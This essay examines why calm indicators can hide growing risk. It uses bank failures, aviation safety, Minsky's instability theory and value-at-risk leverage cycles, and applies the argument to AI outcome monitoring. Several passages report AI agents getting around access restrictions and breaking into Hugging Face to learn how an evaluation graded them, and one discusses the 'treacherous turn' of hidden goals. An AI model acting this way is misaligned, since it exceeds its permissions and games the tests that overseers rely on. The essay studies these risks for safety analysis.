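# Calm Indicators Before Abrupt Failure and the Volatility Paradox

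## What a quiet record can and cannot show

Between June 2004 and February 2007, none of the more than 7,000 banks in the United States failed, the longest stretch without a failure since federal deposit insurance began in 1933. The regulator of national banks wrote in its 2006 annual report that "the picture at year-end was quite positive". Over the next five years, almost 500 banks failed, costing the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, according to Brookings' *When no banks are failing, you've got a silent canary*.

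An aggregate indicator is one figure that sums or averages many separate events, such as the number of bank failures, market volatility, the total catch of a fishery or crashes per mile. Outcome monitoring means governing a system by measuring its results and correcting the system when they worsen. It is convenient because nobody needs to understand how the system works inside, but it relies on figures that measure harm, and harm may come late. In the speech *Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*, the outgoing chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said of the quiet years that "this tranquility masked an enormous increase in risk-taking".

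### Measures of harm and measures of vulnerability

A vulnerability indicator measures how much damage a shock would do, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) distinguishes vulnerabilities from shocks. The Fed regards shocks as inherently hard to predict, so it mostly tracks weaknesses that build up over time: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding that investors could suddenly withdraw. The US Treasury's research office has one index for stress and a separate monitor for vulnerabilities, as Risk.net reported in *US Treasury's research arm revamps systemic risk models*. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, publishes an index of banks' vulnerability to fire sales (forced selling at falling prices), which combines the size of the banking system,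 its leverage and how alike the banks are.

Leverage is total assets divided by the owner's own capital. Someone who buys $100 of assets with $10 of their own and $90 of borrowed money has a leverage of 10, and a 10% fall in prices wipes out their capital. The large American investment banks had, by one measure the FDIC chairman cited, leverage of more than 40 at the end of 2007, so a 2.5% fall would have been enough to wipe out theirs. Volatility is how widely prices swing, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns over a period. It describes price movements that have already happened, and it can leave out the ones that matter. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), the former trader Nassim Taleb shows a portfolio exposed to British interest rates for which a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed, accounts for close to 99% of the variation over twenty years.

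Vulnerability indicators can mislead too. From 2000 to 2007 the risk-weighted capital ratios of the largest American banks, which count supposedly safe assets at less than their full value, hardly changed. Their plain ratio of capital to assets fell from 7% to 5.5%, so leverage rose from about 14 to about 18. A supervisor who watched only the weighted ratio would have missed this rise. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve found banks' capital near historic highs but hedge funds' leverage near all-time highs. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by November hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013. Neither figure shows when a crisis will happen, but high leverage means that a shock of a given size would do more damage.

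### Four kinds of harm

How much a late signal matters depends mostly on whether the harm arrives gradually or abruptly and whether people can restore the earlier state afterwards.

| | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | The American thrift failures of 1980–1994 | Hearing loss from years of factory noise |
| **Abrupt** | The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 | An asteroid impact that kills everyone |

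Gradual harm gives people time to correct it, but they can waste that time. Thrifts were savings institutions that lent mainly for housing. About 1,300 of them, almost a third of the industry, failed over fourteen years, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $132 billion. Regulators could read the figures during those years, but they often responded by letting insolvent thrifts keep operating and count worthless items as capital. The industry recovered in the mid-1990s.

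Noise damages hearing slowly, and regular tests can detect the decline, but the sensory cells of the human inner ear do not grow back. Monitoring is still useful because each bad test is a reason to prevent further loss.

Silicon Valley Bank held more than $200 billion in assets, and 90% of its deposits were uninsured. When it sold securities at a large loss, depositors fled, and regulators closed it on a Friday morning. They closed Signature Bank that Sunday, then protected every depositor at both banks, and the panic subsided. The failure was recoverable for the banking system but not for Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders, so whether a failure is classed as recoverable depends on whose losses are counted.

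No one would be left after the asteroid to use the lesson. Astronomers can look for dangerous objects in advance, but counting past human extinctions does not help.

Outcome monitoring clearly suits harms that are gradual and recoverable. The cases of finance, fisheries, floods and spacecraft all raise the question of whether it also works for harms that are sudden or irreversible. This question has become pressing for AI, where some researchers expect systems that might conceal their aims or fail in ways nobody can reverse. Much of it can be answered with two elementary arguments about evidence.

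### The rule of three

Surgeons who began operating through small incisions in the 1990s often reported series of patients with no deaths or no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is above 30.

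The formula estimates the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a system has run for 1,000 days without failing, the upper bound on its daily failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, its chance of getting through another 365 days is 0.997³⁶⁵, about one in three. Nearly three years of calm are therefore compatible with a two-in-three chance of failure in the next year. Lowering the upper bound on the yearly risk to 1% would take about 300 quiet years. Taleb similarly writes that an observer needs at least 15,000 days of data to judge the frequency of something that happens once in 5,000 days.

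The bound is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate of the risk is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, but it would be odd to reject the new agent for that reason. If a doctor starts from the belief that the two are probably similar, the expected risk after 167 clean cases is 0.022%. Combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

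What people knew beforehand matters a great deal when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues tried several of the starting assumptions that statisticians consider neutral, and the 95% limits for the contrast agent ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. Defenders of a safe-looking system can fairly say that 3/n ignores everything they know about how it works, but their case for safety then rests partly on that knowledge and only partly on the quiet record.

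A worse problem is that the formula assumes a fixed failure rate and independent trials, and neither assumption held for the American banks. If each bank in each month counts as one trial, 7,000 banks over 32 months make 224,000 trials without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 224,000 on the monthly failure rate. At that rate, fewer than six failures would be expected over five years, but almost 500 followed. The trials were not independent because many banks were exposed to the same housing market. The failure rate was not fixed either. Subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, grew from 8.2% of new mortgages in 2003 to 23.5% in 2006, according to the FDIC chairman's figures. Each additional month without a failure lowered the calculated bound while the quality of lending was getting worse.

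### When calm is evidence

The other piece of reasoning is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The odds of a hypothesis against a rival after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Winkler and colleagues apply the rule to a case from one author's family. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test detects 99.9% of affected babies, and the authors put the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, so an affected baby was about 14,000 times as likely to test positive as a healthy one. Since only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, her chance of having it was only 5.3%.

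Now suppose an observer sees a quiet year and wants to judge whether the system is sound or fragile. Assume the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, a sound system has a 95% chance of a quiet year, and years are independent of one another given the type of system. How far the quiet year should shift the observer's belief then depends on how likely a fragile system is to have one.

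| Chance of a quiet year if fragile | Likelihood ratio for one quiet year | Probability of "sound" after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.90 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 63% |
| 95% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 40% |

All four observers have seen the same ten calm years. If fragile systems have visible trouble every other year, a decade of calm is close to proof of soundness. If fragile systems are exactly as quiet as sound ones until they break, even a century of calm is no evidence either way. In the last row, fragile systems are quieter than sound ones, perhaps because someone is suppressing the small failures, so calm is mild evidence of danger.

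The Brookings article agrees with that last row and advises regulators to "get nervous when no banks fail". It argues that banks exist to take risks, so if none fails, all of them must be misjudging risk. Its list of quiet periods, six stretches of a year or more without a failure since 1933, supports this advice only weakly. Four fell between 1945 and 1963, and failures then stayed rare until the end of the 1970s. The fifth, in 1996–97, came several years before a run of record bank earnings. Only the 32-month stretch was immediately followed by a wave of failures. But it was by far the longest, and the 1950s and 1960s make a poor comparison because the law then tightly restricted competition between banks. Six cases are too few to show which row of the table is right.

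Bertrand Russell's 1912 chapter *On Induction* describes a chicken that comes to expect food whenever it sees the man who feeds it every day, until one day he wrings its neck. Russell concluded that repetition can make an expectation more and more probable but never certain, and that the probability is always relative to the facts one has, so a single new fact may change it a lot. A farmer feeds a chicken every morning whether he intends to eat it or keep it, so the likelihood ratio is one and the feedings don't help the chicken tell which he intends. Knowing why farmers keep chickens would have helped more than further mornings of feeding.

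In *The Black Swan*, Taleb credits Russell and turns his bird into a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Each feeding strengthens its statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 it is killed. By the rule of three, the turkey could put the risk for that morning at no more than 0.3%, even though the date of its slaughter was already set. Taleb's general point is that many probability distributions can fit the same past observations but differ everywhere outside them. A friend of his bought a leveraged package of subprime loans, arguing that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe.

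### Records that survivors keep

The turkey's record also lacks an entry for day 1,001, the day it is killed. Only a living turkey can check its record, and it will always find an unbroken run of meals. Studying only the investment funds that are still trading creates a similar but less complete bias, because the funds that collapsed are missing from the sample. A researcher can find the collapsed funds and include them, but nobody can do the same for a failure that leaves no one to record it.

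Philosophers disagree about how much this distorts estimates of risk, and in which direction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who use past frequencies to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes will systematically underestimate the chance of catastrophes that destroy observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* agrees that observers could never find such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates drawn from the historical record.

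### Four views of calm

Most disagreements about quiet records are about the likelihood ratio. Defenders of outcome monitoring say that dangerous systems usually go wrong in small ways first, so a long good record justifies some trust and people can correct mistakes as they appear. Economists who study the volatility paradox think calm can be a bad sign, because low measured risk encourages people to borrow. Others agree that headline figures mislead but say that better-chosen ones, such as leverage or a slowing recovery from small disturbances, do give warning. Some writers on AI fear a "treacherous turn", in which a system with unwanted goals behaves well while it is weak. Good behaviour would then be no more likely from a safe system than from a dangerous one.

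## The case for watching outcomes and correcting mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument for governing by results. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineers, who rebuild a whole society to fit a blueprint, with piecemeal engineers, who change one institution at a time, such as a health insurance scheme. Piecemeal engineers compare the results with their expectations and adjust. Popper preferred their approach because nobody can foresee all the effects of a change, and if a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Officials committed to a blueprint also tend to treat complaints as obstruction, so they lose the information they need to correct it. Popper also argued that a small reform that goes wrong does limited damage and is easy to reverse.

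The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to technological risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, with resilience, the ability to cope with harm once it appears and come out better prepared. He opposed the rule of "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they can show it will do no harm. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, puts this rule at the centre of the book. Wildavsky objected that people mostly find out what is harmful by trying things, so blocking trials also blocks the learning that makes people safer. It can also deny people protection, since a vaccine that injures a few people may save a great many.

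Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had already argued in 1982 that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to handling it. Wildavsky also held that richer societies are healthier, so an expensive safety rule can indirectly cause deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, draws on this in *Risks in the Modern World* to propose a minimum test, that a rule must prevent more deaths than it causes. But a regulator who applies the test in advance has to forecast both numbers, and Wildavsky's case rests on distrust of forecasts.

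### The argument applied to AI

The best-known version of this argument about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed economies over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it. Deployment is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations first want to see a system perform well on less important work, and that leaves time to notice and fix problems. They recommend a policy of resilience, in which companies report incidents, governments build early warning systems, and everyone strengthens defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI, such as email filters and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

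They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan debated the reasons with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries about catastrophic AI risk, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). He is concerned that such limits work until they fail, and then fail all at once. Defenders can improve as models get stronger if weak models spread first, but they will have had no practice if the first model to spread is already very strong.

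Narayanan and Kapoor cite internet security as a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). When worms began spreading between computers, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with better browsers, better patching and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. The US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify restricting what companies release. Thompson points out that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas an AI that improved itself might acquire dangerous abilities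 quickly.

AI companies make a related argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what happens to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this argument on the company's current view that progress will be continuous, so that each system provides practice for the next. If AI were instead going to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing power, developers would learn little from current systems and should treat them with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator.

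OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for very long periods, which staff were using under monitoring and with limited access. The model did things that pre-deployment tests had missed, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

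People found a fault through use and corrected it before wider release. OpenAI has an obvious interest in concluding that deployment helps safety, and the good record it reports after the fix covers only several weeks. But the lesson it draws is fairly cautious. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers need limited use, close monitoring and the ability to roll back.

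### Judging a system nobody can see into

A clean record is most convincing when people also know why a system works. They know little about why large AI models work, so results matter more. Doctors could see what aspirin did for patients, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a model understands medicine can still agree on how many sick patients it missed.

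Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting the illness from its treatment, which the tests had not revealed. Forecasts of AI's social effects have a poor record too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe that the mental health problems linked to chatbots surprised most people, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not materialised.

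When we don't understand how a system works, outcome data is the only evidence we have, but that doesn't make the data more informative. Aspirin's next million patients were much like the previous million, whereas an AI model with a good record in one job may meet quite different conditions in the next. Without knowing how the model works, we can't tell which differences matter.

### How airlines learn from accidents

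Commercial aviation is probably the best example of people learning from failures. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots and controllers had understood the approach clearance differently. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

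The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, clarified the procedures. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and alert the FAA and the airlines. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the causes of crashes and recommends fixes, but it cannot punish anyone. The FAA decides whether to require the fixes.

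Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a commercial flight in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022 the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Better engines, navigation and pilot training contributed to the decline along with reporting, and accident investigations prompted some of those improvements. Aviation also depends heavily on anticipating problems. The legal affairs site Lawfare notes that the FAA has to approve a new aeroplane before it flies.

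### What the method needs

Learning from failures works well when there are many trials, each failure does limited damage, harm shows quickly, people can fix a fault faster than it spreads, and nobody manipulates the measure. Some of these conditions interact. Suppose a hidden fault causes a failure with probability p on each trial, there are k trials a day, and each failure does damage D. People discover the fault only when the first failure happens, and then take T days to identify and fix it. On average, another pkT failures happen during those days. The expected total damage before the fault is fixed is therefore D × (1 + pkT).

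The Boeing 737 MAX is a case where T was too long. Regulators had approved the aircraft without catching a serious flaw in its software, which could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have as many as 15 more such crashes over a lifetime of thirty years or more, roughly one every two or three years. Boeing was working on a fix that would take months, so the expected number of crashes in the meantime was below one, and the FAA let the planes keep flying. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet.

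If a product is spreading during those T days, k and the cost both rise. Airlines receive new aircraft a few at a time, but a software company can give a new model to millions of people in a day. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes a slower approach. Waymo began its driverless taxi trials with safety drivers in fenced-off parts of suburban Phoenix, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg contrasts this with general-purpose AI agents, which companies release widely even though their reliability lags far behind their capabilities. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue more pessimistically that society can no longer reliably absorb new technologies, partly because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones.

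Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include social media and junk food, which may have more to do with how quickly harm becomes visible. A crash is obvious within minutes, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Regulators have been slow to act, and the companies have faced less pressure to improve.

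Aviation had about 40 million flights to learn from in 2024, and near-miss reports add lessons from flights that ended safely. NASA's reports are hard to game because the number of reports is not a safety score and nobody earns a bonus by keeping it low. Unlike aeroplanes, AI agents sometimes look for ways around their inspections. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

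Someone also has to act on the reports. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash before January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board found that helicopters and airliners there had come alarmingly close 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, passing within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

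### Harm that allows no second trial

If D is the loss of everything, people cannot recover from the first failure, however quickly they could have fixed the mistake. Wildavsky partly accepted this point, agreeing that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe.

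Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979) is a letter dated four days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it, he denied that the accident refuted his views, arguing that mistakes are part of life. But engineers had enclosed the reactor in a containment building in case of a serious accident, and the building held in most of the radioactive material. The industry could learn from the accident partly because engineers had prepared for one.

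Catastrophic misalignment means an AI causing disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the question. They conclude that governments should fund research and build resilience before imposing drastic restrictions. But astronomers could settle their question without risking an impact, and nobody has shown that AI researchers can do the same.

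They also expect a dangerous system to show warning signs early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it serious power. When Cotra pressed him, Narayanan agreed that he was assuming clear warning signs would come before it was too late. He thought that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He added that without some observable sign, arguing for costly precautions starts to resemble arguing for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. His argument is a good reason to look for early signs, but not evidence that they will appear. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies.

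Narayanan allows exceptions. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial unexpectedly showed that AI could guide high school students through making smallpox. He said some version of a pause might be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. OpenAI likewise says it may test models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users if their risks become unacceptable.

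In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first getting its aims right didn't seem particularly hard. After the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents in 2026, they called control an unsolved problem. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see the incidents as support for their view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is some evidence that warnings come early. But people are more likely to catch clumsy agents, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people would catch a more capable one.

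These replies narrow the case for outcome monitoring, but it remains strong where people can tolerate the first failure. Where harm is irreversible, the case depends on smaller failures coming first and on people acting on them. The 85 close encounters near Washington were warnings of this kind, but they did not prevent the collision.

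## The case that low measured risk creates danger

People who monitor outcomes treat a good record as information about a system. In finance, that record can also change the system, because lenders and borrowers use it to decide how much debt is safe. If debt grows after each quiet year, a shock that would once have done little harm can eventually cause a crisis.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

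The best-known theory of this kind comes from the American economist Hyman Minsky. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how much of their debt they could pay out of income. Hedge borrowers (unrelated to hedge funds) earn enough to pay the interest and repay the principal. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but not repay the principal, so they must keep replacing old loans with new ones. Most banks are speculative borrowers, although Minsky calls them "hedge units" at that point in the text, apparently by mistake. Ponzi borrowers cannot even pay the interest, and must borrow more or sell assets to cover it.

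Suppose a landlord owes $1,000 at 6% interest and has to repay $100 of the principal this year. With rent of $160 or more, the landlord is a hedge borrower. With rent between $60 and $160, the landlord is a speculative borrower, and below $60, a Ponzi borrower. If a landlord who collects $80 has to refinance at 9%, the interest rises to $90 and the landlord goes from speculative to Ponzi, even though the rent hasn't changed. Minsky thought the same could happen to a whole economy. If the authorities tighten credit to fight inflation when many borrowers are speculative, those borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose whatever net worth they had. Those who are short of cash then have to sell assets, and asset prices probably collapse.

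Minsky summed up the hypothesis in two "theorems". One is that an economy can be stable under some kinds of financing and unstable under others. The other is that long prosperity moves an economy from stable financing to unstable financing, as speculative and Ponzi borrowing displace hedge borrowing. The 1992 paper contains no proof of either and only a sketch of why the shift happens, in which bankers make money by inventing new forms of debt and lend according to the profits they expect. Minsky also acknowledged that governments had become much more willing to intervene since the 1930s, which made a collapse in profits less likely but might add to inflation.

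In Minsky's account, a boom and a crash can happen without an outside shock. Economists call risk exogenous if it comes from outside the system, as when a new technology disappoints, and endogenous if the system's members create it by reacting to prices and to one another.

### How a risk limit raises leverage

In Minsky's account, leverage rises in calm periods because bankers behave as if good times will last. A common method of controlling risk can also raise leverage in calm periods, even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

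A firm's value-at-risk is a loss so large that the firm expects to exceed it only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. Under a value-at-risk limit, the firm holds no more assets than its capital could support if it suffered that loss. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, there is a 1% chance of a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations. The firm's capital must then be at least 2.33 × volatility × assets, so

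maximum leverage = 1 / (2.33 × volatility).

| Measured volatility | Maximum leverage | Capital lost if prices fall 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.7 | 54% |
| 2% | 21.5 | 107% |

When measured volatility halves, a firm may double its leverage, and a 5% fall in prices that would have cost it half its capital now bankrupts it. A more pessimistic firm has the same problem. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) calculates the leverage limit for a firm that assumes the worst distribution of losses consistent with a given volatility. Such a firm would need enough capital to cover a loss of about 7.07 standard deviations, which would limit its leverage to 3.5 at 4% volatility, but the limit would still double to 7.1 at 2%.

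None of this is a mistake if the volatility figure is right. A 5% fall is much rarer in a market with 2% volatility than in one with 4%, and a firm at its limit has the same 1% chance of failure in both. The limit becomes dangerous if the 2% figure comes from a quiet period that is about to end, or if many firms respond to it at the same time.

### From a small loss to forced sales

A firm with $100 of capital and measured volatility of 2% would own $2,146 of assets and owe $2,046 at the limit. If prices fall by 1%, it loses about $21, and its capital drops to $79. Its assets are still worth $2,125, so its leverage has risen to 27, well above the limit of 21.5. To get back to the limit, it must sell $439 of assets to repay debt. After the same fall in prices, a firm that started with the same capital and leverage of 10.7 would have to sell only $104 to return to its starting leverage.

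The price fall also raises measured volatility. If the firm's estimate goes from 2% to 3%, its maximum leverage drops to 14.3, and it must sell about $1,000 of assets, almost half of what it owns, after a 1% fall in prices. Other firms with the same assets take the same losses and see the same rise in volatility, so they sell too. Their sales push prices down further, which causes another round of losses.

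The size of the total fall depends on how much each round of selling lowers the price. If each fall causes another φ times as large, the total is the first fall multiplied by 1 + φ + φ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − φ) when φ is below 1. The total is twice the first fall when φ is 0.5 and ten times the first fall when φ is 0.9. When φ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand express this circularity mathematically in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010). Traders choose their positions according to the risk they perceive, and their trades help determine how risky the market is. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a level of perceived risk that leads people to make trades that produce that same level of actual risk. In *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (2012), they therefore solve for leverage and volatility together. A risk manager who treats volatility as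 given ignores how trading affects it, although this hardly matters for one small firm.

### What banks did before and during 2008

A household that buys a $100 house with an $80 mortgage has leverage of 5. If the house rises to $120 and the mortgage stays at $80, leverage falls to 3. Leverage rises in a boom only if the owner keeps borrowing as prices rise. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2007) found that financial firms that value their assets at current market prices do this. Their leverage is procyclical, which means it is high in booms and low in busts.

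Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, then asked whether value-at-risk could explain the pattern. From 1990 to 2012, when American securities dealers' assets grew or shrank in a quarter, their debt changed by almost the same amount and their capital hardly moved. At eight of the largest American banks and investment banks, value-at-risk per dollar of assets rose more than five standard deviations above its pre-crisis average as the crisis developed. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, these firms' leverage fell by more than five standard deviations, while their ratio of value-at-risk to capital barely changed. The firms were cutting their holdings about as fast as measured risk was rising, as a value-at-risk limit would require.

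Even without regulation, lenders have their own reasons to limit a bank's leverage. In Adrian and Shin's theoretical model, a heavily indebted bank is tempted to gamble because it keeps the winnings while its lenders bear the worst losses, so the lenders restrict its leverage. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, the limit they choose keeps the bank's probability of failure the same in good times and bad. The bank can therefore borrow more when conditions look safer.

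The data fit the rule only roughly, however. If firms followed it exactly, a 1% drop in measured risk would go with a 1% rise in leverage. For the five big investment banks, Adrian and Shin estimated a rise of between 0.38% and 0.48%. At that rate, halving measured risk would increase leverage by 30–40% instead of doubling it. Leverage at the firm in the earlier example would rise from 10.7 to about 14 or 15, and a 5% price fall would cost the firm 70–75% of its capital, a serious loss but one it would survive.

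The evidence is also stronger for the retreat than for the build-up. Measured risk stayed within a narrow band from 2001 to early 2007, and the eight firms' average leverage rose only slightly before the investment bank Bear Stearns got into trouble in March 2008. Risk and leverage match closely mostly during the crisis. The result also depends on measuring capital from the firms' accounts. If analysts use the market value of the firms' shares instead, leverage rises in a downturn because share prices collapse. Adrian and Shin preferred the accounting measure because they wanted to explain how much banks lend.

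### Simulated booms and crashes

Real crises are rare and have many causes, so several economists have tested the mechanism in artificial markets. Aymanns and Farmer's main simulation had one bank, three stocks and a "noise trader" who buys and sells partly at random. They ran it twice from the same starting point. In one run, the bank let its leverage drift as prices changed, and stock prices moved modestly and without a clear pattern. In the other, the bank kept adjusting its leverage to a value-at-risk target, using past prices to estimate risk. Prices repeatedly rose gradually and then collapsed, and they moved far more than dividends did. The bank's estimate of risk was lowest just before each crash.

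This version of the market still had random dividends and trades, so Aymanns and Farmer removed them, leaving one asset, one investor with a fixed amount of capital, and no randomness. The booms and crashes continued at irregular intervals.

A long calm makes the bank highly sensitive to the next surprise, even a price rise, because of how it updates its volatility estimate. Suppose it gives the latest squared price change a weight of 10% and its previous estimate of the variance a weight of 90%, as in the main simulation. If it currently estimates volatility at 4%, a 5% price move raises the estimate to 4.1% and lowers its target leverage by less than 3%. If it estimates volatility at 1%, the same move raises the estimate to 1.8% and lowers its target leverage by 46%. In the simplest version of the model, the price is proportional to leverage, so a cut of that size is itself a crash.

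The bank in these simulations never learns from earlier crashes that its estimates are unreliable. Aymanns and Farmer point out that investors who correctly predicted future volatility could settle into a steady equilibrium. Leverage cycles can occur in models with rational investors too, but backward-looking estimates make them more severe.

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulated competing investment funds that buy an asset when it is cheap. The funds borrow against the asset, and if its price falls too far, the bank makes a margin call, which forces them to repay part of the loan. Random traders supply a steady stream of small shocks. The shock that triggered a crash was usually of ordinary size, and the market had absorbed similar ones many times before.

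When the funds could not borrow, they bought as the price fell, which made the market slightly calmer. When the bank let them borrow up to a leverage of 10, small price changes became even more typical, but very large falls also became much more common. Funds below their leverage limit still bought as the price fell, but funds at the limit had to sell. All the largest price falls came when at least one fund was at its limit.

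Competition between funds increased the danger. In quiet periods the most aggressive funds earned the highest returns and attracted the most money from clients, so average leverage gradually rose. In one run with ten funds, two separate crashes wiped out all but the two most cautious. In a real market, a cautious manager who understood this might still lose clients during the quiet years.

In the value-at-risk account, calm comes first and leverage follows. In the simulated market, leveraged funds also help produce the calm, because they buy whenever the price dips. An observer could reasonably take the low volatility as a sign of a healthy market, even though it came partly from borrowers who would have to sell after a larger fall.

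Thurner and colleagues also let banks tighten their leverage limits when volatility rose. This would be sensible for one bank lending to one fund, but when every bank did it, more funds defaulted than under a fixed limit, at least when maximum leverage was between 7 and 15. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013) found that rules resembling the Basel II bank regulations reduced defaults when leverage was low and increased them when it was high. The rules caused more funds to sell at the same moment.

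### Experts and households

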